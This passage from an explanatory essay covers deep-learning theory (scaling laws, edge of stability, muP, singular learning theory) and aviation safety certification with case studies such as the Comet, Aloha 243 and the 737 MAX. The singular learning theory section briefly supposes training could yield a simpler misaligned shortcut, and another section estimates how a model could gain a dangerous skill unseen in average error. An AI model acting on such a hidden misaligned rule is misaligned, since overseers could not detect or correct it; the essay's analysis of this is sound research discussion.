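Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. One example is the network described earlier, which multiplies its input by one weight, *a*, and then by another, *b*. Suppose the product that best fits the data is *S*, and training takes very small steps from small, equal weights. If the error is ½(*S* − *ab*)², the product *s* = *ab* grows at a rate of 2*s*(*S* − *s*), so it grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches *S*.

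Now suppose two such pairs of weights are learning two separate patterns, with *S* equal to 4 and 1, and both products start at 0.001. The stronger pattern is half learned after 1.04 units of time, when the weaker one is less than 1 per cent learned. The weaker one is half learned after 3.45 units. So the network learns the patterns in stages, strongest first. Realistic networks often behave similarly and learn simple rules before complicated ones.

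Very large networks can also be easier to describe than small ones. Theorists imagine the *width* of a network, the number of units in each layer, growing without limit, and they have found that the result depends on how the network's output is scaled. In one experiment, a network with 200 units learned to imitate a network with three. When the experimenters multiplied its output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those three units, which theorists call "rich" training. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, which theorists call "lazy" training. The error fell in both cases, so the experimenters could not have distinguished the two kinds of training by that alone.

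The next two lines of evidence are simple laws that researchers found by measuring networks, and theories of the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Three of the four results below come from this work.

The last line of evidence is that different networks often end up alike. Image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models. This is encouraging for theorists because behaviour that many systems share probably has a simple cause. But the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it, as the paper acknowledges.

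### Forecasting the error of a model nobody has trained

A *scaling law* is an empirical regularity that links a model's average prediction error to its size, its training data and the computation used. The best-known formula comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it to more than 400 models:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the error, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *E* is the error that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow.

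The formula changed what companies built. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Hoffmann's team found that most large models then had been trained on far too little text for their size. The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. An earlier scaling law had led developers to favour larger models and less data. Both laws fitted their own measurements well.

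A current fit gives a prediction that anyone can compute. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained models with between 48 million and 1.7 billion weights. For the best choice of model size and data, they estimate

*L* = 1.030 + 60.894 × *C*^−0.084

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training. With 10²¹ operations, the formula gives an error of 2.08. With 10²², more than any of their own runs used, it gives 1.89. The error is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. An error of 2.08 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 12.5 per cent, and 1.89 to about 15 per cent.

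Forecasts like this can be very accurate. Before training its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion weights, the open Marin project registered a forecast of the model's final error. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the actual figure, although it was based on runs that used 300 times less computation.

They can also go wrong. Hoffmann's formula adds the effects of size and data independently, but a small model soon stops gaining much from more text. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) raises the sum of the last two terms to a power, *k*, which lets size and data interact. On the team's own models at Meta, this cut the average error of the longest-range forecasts from 5.2 per cent to 0.7 per cent. On another team's models, it made almost no difference at the longest range (2.5 per cent against 2.3), though it helped at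 shorter ones. Ajroldi and colleagues, who estimate *k* at about 0.41, found that the new formula was also more accurate on their 1.7-billion-weight models, which they had left out of the fit.

Nobody has derived the value 0.41 from how training works. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) says that the original formula also lacks theoretical support and conflicts with what theorists can prove about some simple models. Scaling laws are summaries of observed results, and developers rely on them more than on anything else in this field. Videau and colleagues report that leading laboratories predict the results of their biggest training runs almost entirely from power laws in computation.

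### Two explanations of the exponents

The *exponents*, such as 0.084, determine how quickly more computation reduces the error. Small runs pin them down poorly. Suppose the true exponent in the OpenEuroLLM formula were one-sixth, about twice the fitted value, and the floor were higher to compensate. A curve of that kind can pass through the same errors at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ operations:

| Operations | Error, exponent 0.084 | Error, exponent one-sixth |
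|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 10²¹ | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 10²³ | 1.74 | 1.85 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.51 | 1.74 |

The curves differ by at most about 1 per cent over the range they share, but they are far apart ten thousand times beyond it. If a theory gave the exponent, developers would know which curve to trust.

Liu and Gore (2026) defend an exponent of one-sixth in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that generic features of language models fix the scaling exponents and that the details of the text hardly affect them. A model packs more concepts into each layer than the layer has dimensions, so the concepts interfere, and the resulting error is proportional to 1/width. The layers perform similar functions and their errors average out, which leaves an error proportional to 1/depth. The function that turns the network's scores into probabilities slows learning as the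 model becomes more confident, so the error from unfinished training falls as the inverse cube root of training time.

If width and depth grow together, the number of weights, *N*, grows as the cube of the width, so the error from limited size is proportional to *N*^−1/3. With fresh text at every step, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, *D*, so the error from limited data is proportional to *D*^−1/3. Computation, *C*, is about 6*ND*. If *N* and *D* each grow as the square root of *C*, the error above the floor is proportional to *C*^−1/6, and doubling the computation reduces that error by about 11 per cent.

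Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, hold almost the opposite view, that the text itself determines the exponent for data. They start from two measurements. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, roughly as *n*^−β. Seeing more of the preceding text also makes the next token easier to guess, and the uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks as *n*^−γ. (This β is not the one in Hoffmann's formula.)

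A training set of *P* tokens has random noise of about 1/√*P*. A model can detect a link only if it is stronger than the noise, so it can use text up to a distance of about *P*^(1/2β). Substituting that distance into the second relationship gives an error that exceeds the floor by an amount proportional to *P*^(−γ/2β).

For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by AI, the team measured β as 0.88 and γ as 0.325. The predicted exponent is 0.325 ÷ (2 × 0.88), or 0.185. A model trained on ten times as much text should be able to use context from 3.7 times as far back, and its excess error should fall by about 35 per cent. The predicted exponent for Wikipedia articles is 0.141. The team trained small language models on both datasets, and their errors fell at close to the predicted rates.

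This is an explanation in the sense used here, because it uses the properties of a different body of text to give the exponent for that text. The team had to train a good model to measure γ, so it isn't quite a prediction from the text alone. The tests also reached back only a few tens of tokens. Current models use contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds at that length.

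The two theories can't both be right about the same training run. Liu and Gore suggest that the text matters early in training and their own mechanisms take over later. This would reconcile the theories, but it still needs testing, and they call their own proposal a hypothesis. In October 2026, *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob) still described first-principles explanations as limited even in simple settings. Theorists cannot yet reliably derive a realistic model's exponents before anyone trains it. If they could, developers might convert one team's measurements for use on another team's model, as Prandtl did with his seven wings.

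### When training steps are too long

The earlier example in which a weight overshot zero by more each time follows a general rule. If the error is ½*cw*², where *c* is the curvature (how sharply the curve bends), each step at learning rate η multiplies the weight *w* by 1 − η*c*. When η exceeds 2/*c*, that factor is below −1, so each step moves the weight to the other side of zero and further from it. The curvature in that example was 10,000, so the limit on the learning rate was 0.0002.

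In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that networks can keep improving even when the learning rate isn't kept safely below the limit. They trained three designs of network on a standard set of small photographs, using all the images at every step, and tracked the curvature in the steepest direction. The curvature rose steadily to 2/η, the value at which training should become unstable, then stayed at or just above it while the error kept falling over longer periods. The same thing happened at each learning rate they tried, with a different limit each time. They called this the *edge of stability*.

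A network with two weights shows why training doesn't blow up. Let the error be ½*yx*², so that *y* is the curvature in the *x* direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on the curvature is 20. If *y* starts at 21 and *x* at 1, then *x* changes sign at each step and grows in size, as the simple rule predicts. But the error also has a slope of ½*x*² in the *y* direction, so each step also reduces *y*, and by more as *x* grows. After ten steps *x* has reached 1.82 and *y* has fallen to 19.9. The curvature is now below the limit, and *x* begins to shrink.

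In a real network, the curvature keeps rising again, so it hovers near the limit. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out the general form of this braking effect in 2022. Cohen and colleagues later modelled the average path of the weights as ordinary descent with a penalty on curvature, and their predictions closely matched real training runs.

So theorists can explain why the curvature stops rising, but they can explain why it rises only in simplified networks. The most detailed predictions are for training that uses all the data at every step, whereas developers of large models use a small batch at a time. These developers benefit from knowing that the learning rate also steers training towards flatter regions, but they still choose it mostly by experiment.

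### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

A developer can try a hundred learning rates on a small model but not on one that costs millions of dollars to train, and the best rate for a small model is usually too high for a wide one.

A unit in a network adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so positive and negative contributions largely cancel, and weights of about 1/√*n* keep the total near 1. Training moves the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. With Adam, a common training method, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step, so the total can change by about *n*η per step. At a learning rate of 0.004, that is about 1 for a width of 256 and about 16 for a width of 4,096, which is enough to wreck what the unit has learned. Dividing the learning rate by 16 for the wider network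 brings the change back to about 1.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu turned this kind of reasoning into a full set of rules for each part of a network, called the *Maximal Update Parameterization*, or muP. They found that every way of scaling the settings that keeps training stable and useful as the width grows without limit leads to one of two outcomes, much like the lazy and rich training described above. The rules of muP are the ones that let a network of unlimited width still reorganise its internal representations.

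In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained language models of several widths on Wikipedia text, trying a range of learning rates at each width. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the usual rules, but stayed nearly constant under muP. They then tuned the settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7 per cent as much compute as the training.

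Later tests mostly support the method. In 2024 Lucas Lingle tried it on models with up to 10 billion weights and found that it worked in most of the important cases but failed in a few. The same year, Katie Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models with up to 27 billion weights. They found that other ways of scaling the weights could also transfer settings between model sizes if each layer had its own learning-rate rule, and that one of these did better than muP. The reasoning about width therefore seems sound, but muP isn't the only method that follows from it.

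Of the four results, muP is the clearest case of an explanation that developers use. Cerebras, a chip company, used it for some of the language models it released in 2023. Strictly, though, the explanation applies only to networks of unlimited width, and theorists can only partly say why the best settings stop changing at the much smaller widths that developers use.

The alternative is to measure the best learning rate on small models and extend the trend. When Ajroldi and colleagues did this, their forecasts for the 1.7-billion-weight model were off by 28 to 37 per cent, depending on how they estimated the true best rate. That may well be good enough in practice. But they also list two earlier trends, and the three disagree. For a model that grows from 48 million to 1.7 billion weights on the same amount of text, one trend divides the learning rate by 3.6, another by 4.5 and the third by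 13. Each team used different data and designs, and a fitted trend doesn't show which differences matter.

### A simpler answer that is less accurate

*Singular learning theory*, the starting point that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose for a science of alignment, concerns which of several solutions a network learns. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it over more than two decades. In the simplest form of its central result, each solution has a score,

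*n* × loss + λ × log *n*

and the solution with the lowest score is the most probable. Here *n* is the number of training examples, and the loss is the solution's average error on them. The *learning coefficient*, λ, measures complexity. In a classical statistical model it is half the number of adjustable numbers. In a neural network it can be much lower, because many combinations of weights do the same thing. A solution that still works when its weights shift a little in many directions has a low λ and counts as simple.

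Suppose a shortcut has a loss of 0.12 and a λ of 2, while the intended rule has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Training examples | Shortcut | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.2 | 33.0 |
| 1,000 | 133.8 | 134.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,218.4 | 1,046.1 |

With 100 examples, the shortcut wins easily, although it is less accurate. With 1,000 it is barely ahead, and with 10,000 it loses badly. The accuracy term grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the complexity term grows only with the logarithm of that number.

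Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore warn that developers might collect data for which the intended behaviour is the best solution and still get a simpler, misaligned one, because there are too few examples for training to favour the intended behaviour.

More data doesn't help if the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answers on every training example. Their losses are then equal, so only their complexity affects the odds. With the same values of λ, and ignoring smaller terms, the odds in favour of the shortcut are *n*³ to 1, or a million to one with 100 examples and a trillion to one with 10,000. Developers would need examples on which the two rules disagree.

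The theory explains this behaviour for an ideal *Bayesian* learner, which considers every possible setting of the weights and gives more credence to those that fit the data better. Real training follows one path through the weights and may never come near the solution with the lowest score. Researchers have found these ideas a useful guide to when new internal structure forms in real networks, but this does not show that ordinary training obeys the formula. The theory is a promising hypothesis about ordinary training, and developers don't use it to decide how much data of each kind a model needs.

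### Average error says little about abilities

A developer with a perfect scaling law for average error would still not know what the next model could do. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that average error can fall smoothly as models grow, while performance improves steadily on some tasks, stops improving on others, and gets worse on a few.

A rough calculation shows that a model could gain a dangerous skill without a noticeable change in its average error. Suppose the skill affects one token in a million, and gaining it raises the probability the model gives the right token from 0.1 per cent to 90 per cent. The error on that token falls by about 6.8, so the average error falls by 0.0000068. The Delphi forecast was accurate to within 0.2 per cent, which for an error of 2 is 0.004, nearly 600 times as large as that fall.

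Developers can predict a skill better when they already have a test for it. According to FriendliAI, the Marin project also forecast Delphi's scores on standard tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics. It first predicted Delphi's error, then used other models' scores to convert that error into test scores. This method adds a second empirical regularity to the first, and it works only for skills that already have a test.

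None of the four results includes a quantity that represents what a model is trying to do. Singular learning theory comes closest because it addresses which of two rules a network learns, but someone has to describe both rules first.

The 2026 paper compares learning mechanics to physics, research on the mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. Learning mechanics is the furthest of the three from psychology. The paper also points out that people can't write down a formula that tells cats from dogs in a photograph, which is why researchers trained networks to do it.

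### Objections to the possibility of a theory

The most obvious objection is that able people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. The paper answers that researchers have had large networks to study only recently, that experiments on them are quick and cheap, and that physicists and neuroscientists have joined the search. Other sciences also took decades. The reply is fair, but it gives more reason to keep looking than to expect success soon.

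Others object that language models are too complicated for theorists to explain from first principles. The authors agree that this will take a long time, but say that theories of single parts can be useful in the meantime. Their best example is muP. *Quick paper review*, a sceptical post on LessWrong, calls muP the notable exception in a field that has mainly explained things people already knew. The reviewer adds that engineers could have found muP's rules by experiment or from a toy model, and that the engineers they have talked to don't find the rest of the theory useful for language models. The reviewer has since softened this view and credits the tradition behind muP with steady progress and confirmed predictions.

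A toy model can still explain a result. The sum over *n* inputs given earlier is a toy model, and it explains why the learning rate must fall. The reviewer's criticism of the theory's breadth is stronger than the objection to toy models. Learning mechanics isn't meant to uncover the procedure that a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it alone to check a model before release.

A commenter under the review thinks theorists are studying the wrong thing. If sophisticated theories of training help the builders of the best models so little, the important complexity is probably in the data. A 2016 experiment supports part of this. Researchers trained ordinary image networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks memorised the labels perfectly. When trained on real labels with the same methods, the same networks work well on new photographs. So any explanation of why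 networks succeed on new examples has to include the data.

A theory of deep learning must also account for the network, since, as the reviewer puts it, a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. The paper calls for both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it. Cagnetta and colleagues provide a small example by combining two measured properties of text with an assumption about how quickly deep networks use what they can detect.

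The last objection is that people may as well wait, because AI will produce the theory before they do. The paper gives three replies. First, theory is already useful and will become more so. Second, AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the whole subject, and human experts will probably stay involved. Third, people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand, unless they are willing to let the systems police themselves.

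The second reply became dated within five months of the paper's publication, when AI agents settled the official Navier–Stokes problem. That problem had an exact statement, and a program could check the proof, whereas much of the work in learning mechanics is deciding what to measure. But AI agents can also run experiments, and neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on.

The third reply is the strongest. A computer can confirm that a theorem about training follows from its assumptions, but it can't confirm by proof that a real network satisfies them. People drew the wrong conclusion about wings from Lord Kelvin's theorem because its assumptions didn't hold for real air. And if Pachocki is right that OpenAI will need more powerful AI to help it find a theory, people would have to build that AI before they had the theory, and would need some other reason to trust its help.

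## How do we know that airliners are safe?

We know that airliners are safe mainly because very similar aircraft have already flown for hundreds of millions of hours. Officially, though, a manufacturer shows that a new design is safe before it carries passengers, by testing its parts and calculating how likely they are to fail together. LeCun and Decker both cite aviation as a field that became safe without a grand theory. Whether they are right depends on where confidence in a new airliner really comes from.

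### One in a billion

In the United States, a new type of airliner needs the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer's engineers list the ways in which each system could fail and sort them by how bad the result would be. The worse the result, the rarer the failure has to be. These are the limits in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
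|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress for passengers, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from a simple calculation, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*. In the 1970s airliners had roughly four accidents in every million hours of flying, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or four in every 10 million hours. Regulators wanted to cut that to fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft had about a hundred possible failures that could destroy it, and allowed each a hundredth of that limit.

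The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. Under its *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force until 2024, engineers had to assume that any one part could fail on any flight, however unlikely that seemed. The current guidance keeps the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The FAA also gives little weight to a favourable calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen.

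The figure also doesn't cover the strength of the wings and fuselage or their resistance to cracking, which have separate rules. The industry doesn't calculate failure rates for software either. Instead, programmers follow prescribed procedures, which are stricter where a fault would have worse consequences.

### Why no test could show it

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and even a test of that length with no failures would not be enough. If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it survives *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). After *T* hours without a failure, engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate at which a run that long would happen less than one time in 20. Setting e^(−λ*T*) equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate they cannot rule out, λ ≈ 3/*T*.

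If a system runs for 5,000 hours of test flying without a fault, that shows only that it probably fails less than once in 1,700 hours. Showing that it probably fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion faultless hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to fly that long.

Two papers published in 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

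Finding and fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, programmers removed six faults from a program, after which it failed on about one input in 1,300. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. If they tested ten inputs a second, the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why finding and fixing faults improves a program more and more slowly. Testers tend to meet the most frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are rare and removing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only sure way to find out is to start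 testing again.

They also ask how confident someone with no prior opinion about a system should be after seeing it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion. Confidence that it will survive another billion hours must therefore come almost entirely from something other than the observed run.

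Some of our confidence in an airliner's machinery can come from theory and safety margins. An engineer who knows how bolts break can fit one that is twice as strong as necessary and expect it to cope with ordinary loads. Software has no good equivalent, because programs usually fail from odd combinations of inputs rather than from overload.

In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies for 30 years, a failure with a one in a billion chance per hour has about a one in ten chance of ever happening. That seems a reasonable requirement for a system whose failure would kill everyone on board, and Littlewood and Strigini don't conclude that the target is absurd. But nobody can show in advance that the system meets it.

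### When backups fail together

Engineers try to close the gap with redundancy, fitting more parts than the aircraft needs so that it can survive the loss of one. Suppose each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. Testers could check the figure for a single part with about 30,000 faultless trials, then calculate the figure for both parts instead of testing for it.

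Suppose one in a hundred of those failures has a cause that disables both parts at once. The chance of losing both rises to about 1 in a million, a hundred times the calculated chance, even though each part tested alone would perform exactly as before.

The sociologist John Downer describes several failures in *When Failure is an Option* (2009). In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash near Indonesia and lost all four engines. The industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. The crew restarted the engines after gliding down out of the cloud. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the plane's controls. In 1996 a number too large for the software shut down a guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket. The backup, running the same program,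 had already failed in the same way, and the rocket broke up.

Using different programs helps less than one might expect. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, which then ran on a million test inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each of two versions fails on 1 per cent of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 10,000, but both fail on 1 in a million, the same figure as before, even though the programmers had no contact.

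Testers could not easily discover this either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, testers would most likely see no joint failure in a hundred years, and might conclude that the versions were independent.

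A backup can also fail before anyone needs it. If it fails once in 10,000 hours without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, it will be out of order about 5 per cent of the time. If the main part fails equally often, the aircraft will be left with neither about once in 200,000 hours. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) acknowledges that, until recently, American rules did not prevent approval of an aircraft in which such a hidden failure could combine with another to cause a catastrophe. The FAA changed the rules partly in response to accidents and to recommendations that investigators had made as early as 1999.

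Aircraft engineers already know this, and the FAA recommends checking whether a fire, leak, burst tyre or maintenance error could disable several systems at once. But engineers can include a shared cause in a calculation only if they have thought of it.

### Downer's paradox

Airlines now have a very good safety record. The International Air Transport Association, their trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in every 5.8 million. At roughly two hours a flight, that is about one fatal accident in 12 million hours. The rate of fatal accidents from all causes has therefore fallen to about the level that regulators once set as a goal for accidents caused by faulty systems alone.

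In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), Downer argues that the calculations cannot justify this much confidence, even though airliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. His objection is the *problem of relevance*, the difficulty of knowing whether a test or model resembles real use in every way that matters. For example, to find out whether an engine can survive sucking in birds, testers fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because frozen ones lose moisture when they thaw. Experts still disagree about which species to use, how many birds to fire and how fast. Each choice is a judgement about what matters, and nobody can be sure they have thought of everything.

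A small mistake of this kind does little harm in most products, but it becomes serious when engineers try to foresee very rare events. To go from one failure in 10,000 hours to one in 100,000, they have to anticipate circumstances ten times as rare, and to reach one in a billion they have to do this four more times. Downer calls this the "march of nines" in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*.

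Downer's explanation is that, in practice, the industry relies on the performance of earlier aircraft rather than on the calculations. He says the FAA satisfies itself that the changes won't make things worse, then assumes that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones. Airlines provide an enormous amount of *service experience*, evidence from systems in ordinary use. Investigators study the failures, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years, and manufacturers correct their designs. *Design stability*, which means keeping new designs close to old ones, helps these lessons carry over to new aircraft. If a manufacturer stops using rivets, for example, it has little use for what it learned about how they age in salty air.

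The FAA's guidance partly supports him. Engineers assessing a system have to ask whether it resembles an earlier one, and they can cite the earlier one's service record. The FAA also says it has kept the same probability figures since the 1970s because the aircraft approved under them have proved acceptably safe in service.

Still, Downer may rely too much on the total. The world's airlines fly some 80 million hours a year, so they take more than twelve years to fly a billion. Their record can show that the calculated risks are about right when added together, but there is usually too little flying to check the figure for a particular failure on a particular type of aircraft.

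Downer also has trouble saying how much change is too much. Manufacturers built composite materials and electronic flight controls into airliners only after air forces had used them for decades, and he counts this as design stability. But Slayton and Spinardi, whose research he cites, found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as radical. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative engineers are. In Deutsch's terms, that makes Downer's explanation rather easy to vary, since he could describe almost any successful change as small.

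A run of past successes also doesn't justify much confidence by itself. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose method has worked every time. If nobody had an opinion about the method beforehand, the chance that it works again after *n* successes is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successful airliners, there would still be one chance in 12 that the next was a failure. To be more confident, people need reasons to think that the next aircraft resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter, which is the problem of relevance again.

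### The Comet, Aloha 243 and the 737 MAX

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. It flew about twice as high as most of its rivals, so its cabin needed more pressure, and each flight stretched the fuselage and let it relax. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba. Engineers did not know why, but they made dozens of changes to guard against the causes they could think of. The aircraft returned to service in March, and another Comet broke up sixteen days later.

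De Havilland had tested a section of fuselage for metal fatigue, and it had survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure. The two lost aircraft had made only 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. But the company had earlier subjected the same section to about twice the normal pressure to prove its strength. That overload stretched the metal slightly at the corners of the windows. When the pressure dropped, the surrounding metal squeezed those places, which made them slower to crack than the same places on the aircraft the section represented.

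Investigators at Farnborough put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized its cabin until it burst, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The crack had started at the corner of a window. Engineers already knew the basic theory, that stress concentrates at corners and repeated loading cracks metal. But de Havilland had not calculated the stress at the corners accurately and had relied on its own testing. It could not draw on experience either, because no other airliner had flown so high so often.

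By 1988 the industry knew far more about fatigue. On 28 April that year, an eighteen-foot length of cabin roof tore off an old Boeing 737, Aloha Airlines flight 243, at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died. The pilots landed the aircraft with everyone else on board.

Boeing had designed the fuselage to survive cracks. As Downer explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), straps divided the skin into ten-inch panels, so that a growing crack would turn and open a small flap, letting the air out without destroying the aircraft. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Engineers expected inspectors to find any fatigue crack well before it reached that length.

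On this aircraft, the glue between the sheets of skin had failed in places and salt water had seeped in. The rivets then carried loads that the glue should have shared, and tiny cracks formed at many rivet holes along the same line. The cracks suddenly joined into one that was too long for the straps to stop. The theory Boeing used was sound for a single crack. The fatigue tests had used new fuselage sections with good joints that had not been exposed to decades of damp and salt.

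Boeing already knew from service experience that the glued joints on early 737s could come apart and that the skin could crack as a result. Downer calls the accident an "epistemic accident", meaning one caused by a mistaken but well-founded belief, and argues that such accidents are unavoidable. The official investigators also blamed Aloha's maintenance programme. Both explanations can be true, because better inspections might have caught the cracks even while everyone misunderstood what the cracks could do.

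The 737 MAX is harder to excuse. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an airframe from the 1960s, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. To compensate, it added software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

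Boeing made mistakes in its safety analysis, but no gap in aerodynamics was to blame. The company assumed that pilots would recognise the fault within seconds and correct it. It therefore did not class the fault as catastrophic, so the rule against catastrophic single failures did not apply. When Boeing tested pilots' responses to the nose-down movement in a simulator, it left out the false sensor reading and the confusing warnings that came with it. The long record of earlier 737s was no guide to the software's safety, because those aircraft didn't have it.

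After the first crash, the FAA estimated that there could be about 15 more over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying. After the second crash, Congress passed a law in 2020, and as a result the FAA's current guidance places more emphasis on how manufacturers document possible failures and how quickly pilots respond to them.

The MAX exposes a weak point in design stability. Boeing had commercial reasons to present the aircraft as another 737, because pilots would then need little retraining. Downer accepts that regulators can never define exactly what counts as a light modification, and says safety therefore depends on the culture of the companies that make these judgements. He thinks Boeing's culture has declined. His evidence includes a panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, apparently because someone had left out the bolts.

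### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Downer's argument implies that an airliner with a radically new design should be less safe, even if it passes the same kind of assessment. His example is Concorde, which cruised at more than twice the speed of an ordinary jet and needed an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that tilted so the pilots could see the runway. The FAA still uses probability figures that engineers worked out for Concorde, so much of the method of calculation comes from the airliner with the least experience behind it.

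Only 14 Concordes entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003. For most of that time nobody died on one. But even 50,000 flights without a crash would be consistent, by the 3/*T* rule, with a true rate as high as one crash in 17,000 flights. In July 2000 a Concorde ran over a strip of metal while taking off from Paris. A tyre burst, debris struck the wing and caused a fuel tank to leak, and the aircraft caught fire and crashed.

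Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. Its single crash is too little evidence for an exact figure, since it is consistent with any true rate between about one crash in 9,000 flights and one in two million. Even the lowest of those rates is nearly three times the 2024 average for all airlines, so he is probably right that Concorde was less reliable. Lack of experience was only part of the problem, though. Burst tyres had punctured a Concorde's fuel tanks at Washington in 1979, and the changes that followed did not prevent the crash in Paris.

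Downer's more important example is nuclear reactors. American regulators approve them in much the same way as airliners, by testing parts and combining the results in calculations, but there were only about 400 reactors in the world in 2011. If all of them had run without an accident since the first commercial plants opened in the 1950s, the 3/*T* rule would still allow a rate as high as one accident in about 65 million hours. Reactor designs also vary much more than airliner designs, and builders adapt each plant to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts said that people could learn little about other reactors from the ones that failed. Downer answers that accident-free years at other reactors must then be irrelevant too.

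A good theory of a machine doesn't cover everything that can happen to it. Reactor builders had a good theory of the chain reaction from the start, but the engineers at Fukushima could not have used it to work out the height of a tsunami. They had also put backup generators where one flood could reach them.

Downer's comparison shows only that nobody can know a reactor's failure rate as well as an airliner's, not that reactors are dangerous. The nuclear industry could copy some of what aviation does. France, for example, built most of its reactors in a few large series, so a fault at one plant is often a useful warning to others. But a few dozen reactors will never accumulate as many operating hours as airliners do.

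### Does engineering need certainty?

The historians of engineering Vincenti and Edward Constant would say that sociologists such as Downer worry too much. Vincenti describes engineering as a practical discipline in which usefulness matters more than truth. Constant makes the same point by observing that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Engineers who use a theory they know to be wrong, as Prandtl did when he treated air as frictionless, can still build a good wing.

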